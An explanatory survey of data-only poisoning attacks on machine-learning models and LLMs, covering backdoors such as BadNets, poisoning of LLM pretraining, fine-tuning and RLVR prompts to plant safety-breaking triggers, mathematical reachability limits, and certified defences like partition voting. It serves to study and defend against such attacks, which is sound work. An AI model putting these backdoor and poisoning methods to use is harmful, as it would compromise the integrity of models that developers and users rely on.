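# Data-only poisoning attacks: what changing the training data alone can and cannot do to a model

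## How training data shapes a model, and what a data-only attacker can touch

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training examples. The attacker adds altered or invented examples to the training set, the victim trains on them without noticing, and the model then behaves in a way that suits the attacker. It may make more mistakes, or it may work normally until a particular mark appears in its input. The first such attacks, in 2006 and 2008, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms and spam, according to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Interest has grown with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because their developers take much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can write.

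A data-only attacker can change the training data but cannot falsify the computation, rewrite the code or edit the finished model directly. Those attacks require access to the right machine. The data-only attacker can affect the model only through what the victim's unmodified training procedure does with the examples.

### From examples to weights

A model is a function $f(x,\theta)$ that computes an output from an input $x$ using a large number of adjustable weights $\theta$. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel brightnesses and the output is one score per class. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training set $D$ is a list of pairs $(x,y)$, where the label $y$ is the output the trainer wants for $x$. When a language model learns from web text, each token serves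 as the label for the text before it, so nobody has to write labels separately, and whoever wrote the page supplied both $x$ and $y$.

A loss function $L$ turns the gap between output and label into a number, and the aim of training is to make that number small. The tool for this is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny increase in that weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, draws a small batch of examples $B$, averages their gradients and moves every weight a little way downhill. Write $g(x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss on one example at the current weights. If some of the batch is poisoned, one step of training is

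$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}g(x,y)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}g(\tilde x,\tilde y)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the tilde marks the attacker's examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the update in much the same way and point out that it is a plain sum, from which it is hard to recover the individual examples.

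Poison enters only through the second sum, so an attacker who controls data does not control the update. The attacker can add only gradients that some input and label produce under the victim's loss at the model's current weights, and averaging over the batch dilutes them. Once the model confidently gives a poisoned example the attacker's chosen label, the gradient of the usual losses is close to zero and the example has little further effect. The poison also acts indirectly by shifting the weights at which SGD computes the next clean gradients, and after thousands of steps the influences of the poisoned and clean data are thoroughly mixed.

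It is often easier to step back from the individual updates and treat the whole of training as one function. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write $\theta=M(D)$: data goes in, weights come out. The letter $M$ hides a good deal, namely the architecture (the network's structure), the loss, the learning rate, the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive. The last two normally come from a random number generator, and *MetaPoison* (2020), which presents a method for crafting poisoned images, treats them as the two sources of randomness that an attacker has to reckon with. With that randomness written out as $r$, the attacker's problem is

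$$\max_{\tilde D\in T(D)} J\big(M(\tilde D,r)\big),$$

where $T(D)$ is the collection of training sets within the attacker's reach and $J$ scores the finished model from the attacker's point of view. An attacker who does not know $r$ can only look for poison that works on average over it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, took this picture literally. They differentiated through complete training runs to compute how a property of the final model changes with the training set, and used the result both to select good data and to craft poison.

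### What counts as data-only

In a data-only poisoning attack, the attacker only changes or adds training examples. In the formula, the attacker picks $\tilde D$ and the victim keeps $M$ and $r$. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) likewise assumes that the attacker can poison a fraction of the training set but has no access to the loss, the schedule or the architecture. NIST similarly distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

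A data-only attacker might alter, replace, add or delete training examples. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker alter up to $n$ existing examples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\epsilon=0$ allows only label changes, which is called label flipping, and setting $\nu=0$ allows only input changes. In a looser version, the attacker replaces up to $n$ examples with arbitrary ones. Adding examples, as someone does by publishing a web page, comes close to this looser version, except that no clean example is removed. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and remark that researchers have hardly explored deletion.

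Poison is clean-label if a human labeller would agree that its labels are correct for what the examples show, and dirty-label otherwise. Fendley and colleagues observe that researchers seldom ask human labellers and instead keep the change to the input too small for anyone to see. This substitute works better for pictures than for text, where inserting the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker can therefore produce dirty-label poison without changing any labels.

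What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, with almost none, and calls everything in between "gray-box". *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives a scale for poisoning that runs from an attacker who has only the training data to one who also has the test data, the model and the training procedure. Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows even the weights at every step but can still change only the data. Hardly any real attacker knows that much, but the assumption is useful for proofs because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

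Researchers also specify a poison budget, either as a count or as a share of the training set. Shares are easy to misread because the denominator varies. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 2% was enough to plant a behaviour that appeared on over 90% of the relevant test prompts. The 2% refers to the 4,500 examples of refusals in a training set of 24,500, so the poison came to 90 examples, less than 0.4% of the whole set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by giving the attacker a fixed number of examples.

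### Three aims, and a patch in the corner

An availability attack aims to ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs until the model is useless. A targeted attack forces a chosen error on one or a few particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker, and stays hidden otherwise. These aims correspond to different choices of the score $J$, and the literature is fairly consistent about them, though the names vary (*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, uses the terms "sample-generic" and "sample-specific" goals). A backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger into an input after the model is in use. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. If the trigger is something ordinary users supply themselves, such as a topic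 of conversation, the attacker doesn't need to control the test data.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, added a bright mark to the bottom-right corner of each copy, and labelled it as the next digit up, so that a marked 3 was labelled 4. The mark is the trigger, and the trigger rule is the function that determines, for every possible input, whether it counts as a trigger. After training on the original and marked images together, the network misread 0.48% of clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data, and it gave more than 99% of the marked digits the label that the attacker wanted. These results illustrate the field's two basic measurements, clean accuracy (the share of ordinary test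 inputs that the model gets right) and attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears).

*BadNets* is not a pure data-only case. In some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before training would converge. Their scenario allowed it, because their attacker is a contractor who trains the network for a customer. The customer fixes the architecture, but the contractor may alter the training procedure at will or even set the weights by hand. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small version with fixed training settings. They used 8,000 training images, put a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of some of them and relabelled those as 0. For comparison they also flipped labels at random. These are their MNIST results at a poisoning rate of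 5% of training images:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |

The attack success rate here excludes test images of zeros, because classifying a zero as a zero is not evidence of an attack.

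The gradient explains why the backdoor reduces accuracy so little. In logistic regression on raw pixels, the gradient for the weight that joins pixel $j$ to class $c$ is $(p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c])\,x_j$, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$ and $\mathbf 1[y=c]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The corner of an ordinary digit is black, so $x_j=0$ there and clean images contribute nothing to the corner weights. Only the marked images change those weights, and they all push towards class 0. Khan and Abusaqer standardised the pixels first, so the separation in their runs was less exact. The same poison also works perfectly on the random forest, which is a vote among decision trees and uses no gradients. The definition of data-only poisoning therefore doesn't depend on gradient descent, although most of the mathematics assumes it.

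Attack success is harder to measure when the output is text. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves to decide which ones complied with a harmful request, while other researchers use a program to score each answer between 0 and 1. Comparing attack success rates across papers therefore requires checking how each paper measured success.

### Where outsiders can reach a language model

An LLM goes through several stages of training, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning,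 the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Preference training has two common forms. In the first, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The usual algorithm for this is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In the second, developers train the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model, as in DPO (direct preference optimisation).

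*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that pretraining is the most exposed stage because an outsider can reach it by placing content on the web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), this includes content on sites that belong to someone else. The agentic backdoors paper describes post-training as out of reach for arbitrary web users. However, paid annotators and volunteers can reach it by contributing data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, whose submissions are hard to vet. It is less clear how practical this route is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mentions infiltrated contractors as a possibility but adds that researchers have studied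 its feasibility less.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need human labels, but an attacker can still poison its prompts. An automatic checker provides the reward by testing whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs. Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, essentially robust to preference poisoning because no human comparisons are involved. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checker alone and poisoned only the prompts, which they wrote so that harmful answers earned reward and refusals lost it. With less than 2% of the training set poisoned, they planted a backdoor that cut performance on safety tests by 73% on average when the trigger was present.

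### Powers beyond the data

Data is the route that most published backdoor attacks take, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), but an attacker may have other powers. From weakest to strongest, roughly, they are:

1. Data fixed in advance. The attacker supplies examples before training starts and then waits.
2. Data chosen anew at each step. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) models a system that learns continuously while an attacker watches it; at each step there is a fixed probability that the next data point is the attacker's.
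3. Gradients. In federated learning, where many participants compute updates on their own machines and send them to a server, a dishonest participant can send a vector that no real example would produce.
4. Data order. The attacker decides when the model meets each example.
5. Loss code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes malicious code that makes poisoned inputs on the fly while it computes the loss, so that the attacker never needs to see the training data.
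6. Randomness. The attacker tampers with the random number generator behind the starting weights and the batches.
7. Architecture. The attacker builds the backdoor into the structure of the network, for example into an activation function, or into the tools that generate that structure, a family of attacks that *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys.
8. Weights. The attacker edits the finished numbers and needs no training at all.

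Only the first two powers are data-only. The ranking is only approximate, because the powers are not nested. Someone who can send arbitrary gradients can imitate any poisoned example, whereas someone who controls only the order of the training data can use only the existing examples. The top two places are also debatable. As Gu and colleagues point out, the obvious way to build a backdoor is to add a second network that detects the trigger, and an attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit that detector into the existing weights. Some attacks are not on the list because they happen after training. *ImpNet* (2022), for example, inserts a backdoor while a compiler translates the finished model into machine code.

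### Cases near the border

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison is a data-only attack, even though it changes what a later stage of training rewards. The reward model $r$ learns by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The swap exchanges $y^+$ and $y^-$ but leaves this formula unchanged. If PPO follows, the poisoned data alters the reward model, which then alters the language model, without the attacker changing any code in either stage.

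Training data written by another model counts too, since the definition depends on how the attacker's influence reaches the model, not on who wrote the text. Suppose an attacker tampers with the weights of a model that a developer uses to write practice answers. This is weight tampering against the model that writes the answers, but a data-only attack against the developer's own model, which trains on them. The attacker's budget may be very large, as the tampered model may have written the entire training set. The distinction is a little less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model under training writes the answers. Sanderson and colleagues point to an attack on a decentralised form of GRPO in which untrusted machines generate those answers. An attacker who controls such a machine has the second power on the list, choosing data anew at each step.

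An attacker who only reorders clean data falls outside the definition, because order belongs to $M$ and $r$, which a data-only attacker leaves to the victim. The exclusion matters because reordering alone can plant a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues searched clean data for examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch and fed those to the model instead. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an attacker with access to the model's internals planted a backdoor this way with a success rate of 91% (±13 points), compared with 99% for ordinary poison. Adding extra copies of a clean example before training begins, however, is data-only, because it changes the dataset.

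The hardest case to classify is an attacker who poisons a dataset, trains a model on it in the ordinary way and publishes the weights. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning by whether the attacker altered the training procedure and whether the attacker or the victim ran it. These two signs usually agree, but here the attacker ran an unaltered procedure. The resulting model is good evidence about data-only poisoning, because a victim who ran the same procedure on the same data should get much the same result. The threat, however, belongs with attacks on the weights, because the attacker could have tried many random seeds, thrown away the failures or edited the result, and a person who downloads the file can't tell. *BadNets* is a borderline case, and its changes to the step and batch sizes are a reason to treat its success rates as slightly high for an attacker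 who has only the data.

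## Mathematical limits on what a given amount of poison can do

A data-only attacker who wants a model to have a particular set of weights has to find examples that make training stop there, and for many sets of weights, no such examples exist within the amount of poison allowed. Two methods quantify this limit. Reachability analysis calculates the least poison that could make training stop at a given set of weights. A certificate proves that no poison below a certain amount can change a given prediction.

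### Where training can come to rest

Gradient descent stops moving when the average gradient over the training set is zero. A poisoned training set is a mixture, so at the resting point the clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel. Let $\lambda$ be the poisoning rate as a share of examples, $g$ the average gradient of the clean examples at the attacker's target weights, and $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisoned examples at the same weights. Training can rest at the target only if

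$$(1-\lambda)\,g+\lambda\,g_p=0.$$

The poisoned term must point exactly the opposite way from the clean term and have the same length. If no poisoned example can produce a gradient longer than $B$, then the average can't be longer than $B$ either, so $(1-\lambda)|g|\le\lambda B$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{|g|}{|g|+B}.$$

Here $|g|$ measures how strongly the clean data push the weights away from the target. It is zero at the weights clean training would have found, and usually large at weights that do badly on clean data. $B$ depends on the loss and on which inputs the victim accepts.

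A model with one weight shows how much $B$ matters. Suppose the weight $\theta$ estimates the mean of a list of numbers, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ and gradient $\theta-x$. The training set holds 1,000 numbers, including any poisoned ones. The clean numbers average 0, and the attacker wants the estimate to be 0.1. If any number is allowed, one poisoned value of 100 among 999 clean ones is enough. If every value must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker does best by supplying 1s and needs 100 of them.

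The bound gives both answers. At $\theta=0.1$ the clean gradient is 0.1. A poison value of 100 has gradient −99.9, so the bound is $0.1/(0.1+99.9)$, or one in a thousand. For a value of 1, the gradient is −0.9 and the bound is $0.1/(0.1+0.9)$, or one in ten. A value of −1 has a longer gradient, 1.1, but it points the same way as the clean gradient and so can't cancel it. Using 1.1 for $B$ would give a floor of 8.3%, which is true but too low. The sharper bound uses the longest gradient that opposes the clean one.

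*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) turns this cancellation condition into a general test of which weights poison can reach. For least-squares regression, which fits a line or plane to numerical data, any amount of poison above zero can reach any weights if the attacker may use arbitrarily large numbers, because the gradient, $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, then has no upper limit. In the paper's experiments on two-dimensional data, the attack reached its target line with every amount of poison tested. With smaller amounts, the poisoned points lay farther from the clean ones, which presumably makes them easier to filter out.

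### The threshold for classifiers

Classifiers do have a limit, even when the attacker may use inputs of any size. Take logistic regression with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and let $t=y\,(w\cdot x)$ be the margin of an example under the target weights $w$. The margin is positive if the target model classifies the example correctly, and large if it does so confidently. The component of the gradient that makes the weights grow or shrink as a whole is

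$$\langle w,\nabla_w L\rangle=\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

A misclassified example can push the weights to shrink with unlimited strength. A correctly classified example pushes them to grow, but the strength of that push peaks at about 0.28, when $t$ is about 1.28. It is limited because a larger input increases $t$, which also makes the model more confident, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with confidence.

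Now suppose the attacker wants weights that confidently misclassify much of the clean data. The clean examples push those weights to shrink, so the poison has to push them to grow, and no poisoned example can contribute more than 0.28. Let $\varepsilon_d$ be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The condition of Lu and colleagues is then

$$\varepsilon_d\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{0.28},\,0\right\}.$$

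An attacker who adds less poison than the threshold $\tau$ cannot make training settle at $w$. In a two-class linear model with unrestricted inputs, any amount above $\tau$ is enough if the poison is chosen well. If the victim restricts the inputs, the attacker may need more than $\tau$, but never less. Computing $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

With more classes, the condition is still necessary but may no longer be sufficient, and the upper limit on each example's push rises, reaching about 1.1 for ten classes. The same inequality holds for a neural network when applied to the last layer alone, but it is a weaker test because the poison must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers.

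### Gradient canceling

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold with an attack they call gradient canceling. It starts from a finished set of bad weights. To obtain these, they used an existing method that edits a model's weights directly, doing as much damage as it can for a given size of change. The attack computes the average clean gradient at those weights, then adjusts the poisoned inputs to minimise

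$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,g+\varepsilon_d\,g_p\,\big|^2,$$

leaving their labels alone. The target weights stay fixed throughout, so the search involves no retraining. Afterwards, Lu and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together and measured how much accuracy it had lost.

The table gives the losses in percentage points and the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean set, so 100% means half of the combined training set is poison. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, and TinyImageNet is a larger collection of small photographs. The ResNets are standard deep networks for images.

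| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Loss from editing weights directly | Threshold $\tau$ | Loss at 3% poison | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% | Loss at $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
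| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the threshold, the retrained models do nearly as badly as the models with edited weights. Lu and colleagues also tried targets whose thresholds were above the budget, and for those the combined gradient never reached zero. For comparison, the attack in their earlier paper, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, lowered the same models' accuracy by 1 to 6 points at 3% poison.

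These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss at 3% poison fell from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. This is again the effect of $B$, since a smaller range of inputs means weaker opposing gradients. The attacker also needs to know the architecture and the clean training data.

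Lu and colleagues computed the thresholds in the table with the two-class ceiling of 0.28 because it predicted their experiments better. But the floor they prove is about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about eleven times lower for TinyImageNet.

### Same behaviour, different weights

Logistic regression lost 23 points of accuracy at a poisoning budget of 3%, which is far below every threshold in the table. These results are consistent because $\tau$ measures how much poison is needed to produce one exact set of weights. An attacker usually wants a behaviour, which many sets of weights can produce, and some of those sets require much less poison.

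Scaling is the simplest case. A two-class linear classifier predicts by the sign of $w\cdot x$, so halving all its weights makes it less confident without changing its predictions. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold fell from 115% to 54% and the loss at 3% poison rose from 23 points to 44.

They also give an example small enough to check by hand. Three training points lie on a line, at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two have positive labels and the middle one has a negative label. Logistic regression fits these points best by giving each a two-thirds probability of being positive. Doubling its weights raises that probability to four-fifths without changing any predicted label. Clean training already produces the original weights, so reaching them requires no poison. Reaching the doubled weights requires poison equal to about 67% of the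 clean set, which here means adding two positive points in the middle so that four of the five labels are positive.

To prove that a behaviour is out of reach, one would have to rule out every set of weights that produces it. Lu and colleagues' definition allows a set of targets instead of one, but they concede that checking a very broad set may be computationally infeasible.

Reachability can also overstate what poison can do, because training does not necessarily end at a given point where the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero at low points of the loss, but also at peaks and saddle points. Logistic regression has a bowl-shaped loss, so training moves toward the lowest point if one exists. A neural network's loss has many points with zero gradient, and the starting weights and the order of the data influence which one training reaches. Poison can therefore satisfy the cancellation equation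 exactly while training ends at different weights. Some trigger rules are also too hard to learn from examples, even though weights that compute them exist.

Training of large models often stops before the average gradient reaches zero. If the average gradient still has length $\delta$ when training stops, the same algebra gives only $\lambda\ge(|g|-\delta)/(|g|+B)$. A short training run can therefore end at weights that a longer run on the same data would move away from.

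For small budgets it is possible to calculate how far the resting point moves. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did so for smooth losses. If $H$ is the curvature of the clean loss at its lowest point, a small poisoning rate $\lambda$ moves the resting point by approximately

$$-\lambda H^{-1}g_p,$$

where $g_p$ is the average poisoned gradient at the clean optimum. The weights move farthest in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat. Since the clean loss starts at the bottom of a bowl, it rises only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. In the example with the mean, 10% of 1s moves the estimate by 0.1 but raises the clean loss by just 0.005. The attacker's own score $J$ has no reason to be at the bottom of a bowl there. By the same expansion it generally changes in proportion to $\lambda$ itself, which helps to explain how poison can plant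 a hidden behaviour while clean accuracy barely moves.

Halder and colleagues pretrained small language models on partly corrupted text and found that the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, grew as a fractional power of the poisoning rate. The power changed with model size and training time. They prove that smooth losses around a well-defined optimum don't generally produce fractional powers, then build a regression model that does. In their model, some of the useful signal comes from rare, extreme examples, so a learner that cuts off extreme values to limit the poison's influence also loses that signal.

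If the chance of a value above $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, the damage in this model grows as $\lambda^{q/(q+2)}$ when the number of features keeps pace with the amount of data, and as $\lambda^{2-2/q}$ when data is plentiful. For $q=3$, those powers are 0.6 and 1.33. With a power of 0.6, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage only about fourfold, whereas the square law predicts a hundredfold reduction. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that this explains what happens in language models, and that possibility makes the square law a poor basis for assuming that a little poison in a real corpus does negligible harm.

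### Certificates by partition and vote

A defender can get a firmer guarantee by limiting how much of the model any single example can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), do this with many small models and a vote:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding poison can't move a clean example to another partition.
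2. The defender trains one classifier on each partition. The examples go in sorted order and the random seed is fixed, so the same partition always produces the same classifier.
3. The $k$ classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has 150 votes and the runner-up has 59. The most that one poisoned example can do is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 91 by two. After 45 such moves the count is 105 to 104 and the prediction stands; a 46th would reverse it. The prediction therefore has a certificate of 45 inserted examples, whatever those examples contain. In general the certificate is

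$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-b}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the runner-up is whichever rival gives the smallest result.) Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the new version may land in a different partition. A vote of 150 to 59 thus covers only 22 altered examples.

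The proof makes no assumptions about the loss, the gradients or the poison, and it works for any deterministic training method. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool classifiers trained on clean data. The proof shows that poison within the budget cannot change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified.

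The main drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with total training time calculated from their time per partition on a single GPU. The certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Data | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Certificate at 50% certified accuracy | Total training time |
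|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

No certificate can exceed half the number of partitions, so large certificates need many partitions. But with 3,000 partitions of MNIST, each classifier trains on about 20 digits and labels only half of the test set correctly. The vote makes up for this because handwritten digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate, and even with 50, the certificate covers only 9 poisoned examples in a training set of 50,000.

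The defender can guarantee much more if the attacker can alter only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every classifier can learn general visual features from all of them, and the defender needs to partition only the labels. Using this method with 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a certificate against 392 flipped labels.

Wang and Feizi tried DPA on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network chose the right class 52.53% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three partitions and 18.29% with sixteen. Even with sixteen, no certificate could exceed eight examples. Training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 because Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller partitions. Prediction became slower because every classifier has to vote. Sixteen classifiers took 119 seconds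 to label 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the single network. When the system could name 100 candidate classes for each photograph, the share of photographs with the right class among the candidates fell only from 97% to 83%.

An attack usually needs more poison than the certificate implies, because it often takes several poisoned examples to change one classifier's vote. Wang and Feizi used 32 poisoned photographs to plant a simple backdoor, a black square on the image. It succeeded on 70% of test images against the single network but on only 23% against sixteen classifiers. With 384 poisoned photographs, the success rates were 98% and 97%, so using sixteen classifiers gave almost no advantage.

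Whether DPA's protection outweighs the loss of clean accuracy depends on the model. Lu and colleagues ran gradient canceling against DPA on MNIST with poison equal to 0.8% of the clean set. For the convolutional network, using 3,000 partitions reduced the accuracy lost to the attack from 2.77 points to 1.52, but lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 93.15%. For logistic regression, DPA lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points but reduced the loss from the attack by 4 points, so accuracy under attack was higher with DPA than without it.

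### Calculating the worst case exactly

DPA's guarantee is provable because DPA changes how the defender trains. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that keeps ordinary gradient descent and calculates the worst possible poisoning of it. They write the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test as one very large optimisation problem, called a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. "Mixed-integer" means that some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a given example, and others are ordinary numbers, such as the weights after each update.

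As a solver searches for the most damaging attack, it tracks two figures: the damage done by the best attack found so far and a ceiling on the damage that any attack within the budget could do. When the two meet, the solver has proved that the attack it found is optimal. If time runs out first, the ceiling is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible damage.

This avoids both problems with reachability. The program follows the actual path of training, so the number of resting points doesn't matter, and it scores what the finished model does instead of requiring particular weights. In one of Sosnin and colleagues' examples, the attacker could shift 50 of 320 labels in a regression task on diabetes patients and aimed to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal poison made the loss swing up and down, so training never settled at a resting point.

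However, the method works only for tiny models. All the experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. One of them, on measurements of iris flowers, trained for 16 updates (four passes through 80 examples in batches of 20). On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that its attack was optimal only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, and every extra example, update or weight adds unknowns.

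The certificate also applies only to one set of starting weights and one data order, so a new random seed requires a new calculation. It covers poisoned examples that replace the originals in the same batch, but not added examples. Methods that compute looser bounds one update at a time can handle larger models, but Sosnin and colleagues found that they gave no guarantee on these small datasets, with a certified accuracy of 0%.

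### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

On hard tasks, DPA certifies robustness only to small amounts of poison, and a better defence might do much more. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how much better any defence could be. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can reliably predict an input's most probable label. The conjecture says that if the training set has $N$ examples, an attacker who knows the true distribution of the data can reduce the prediction to guesswork by inserting or deleting about $N/n$ examples on average, up to a constant factor, whatever learning method the defender chooses. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 could withstand something like 50 poisoned ones.

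This follows from comparing two possible worlds that generate slightly different data and have different right answers for the input. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. A learner can't reliably tell the worlds apart with fewer than about $1/\delta$ examples. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one world look exactly like $N$ examples from the other by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. A smaller $\delta$ therefore makes the distinction harder to learn and reduces the amount of poison needed to erase it.

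Wang and colleagues worked out three cases. In the first, there are $k$ groups of inputs and $k$ labels, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. This takes about $k$ clean examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the training set defeats any learner that treats the labels alike. In the second, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for $m$ inputs, and the corresponding figures are about $m$ clean examples and $1/m$ of the training set. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the bounds on the number of clean examples needed and the share of poison are again inversely proportional.

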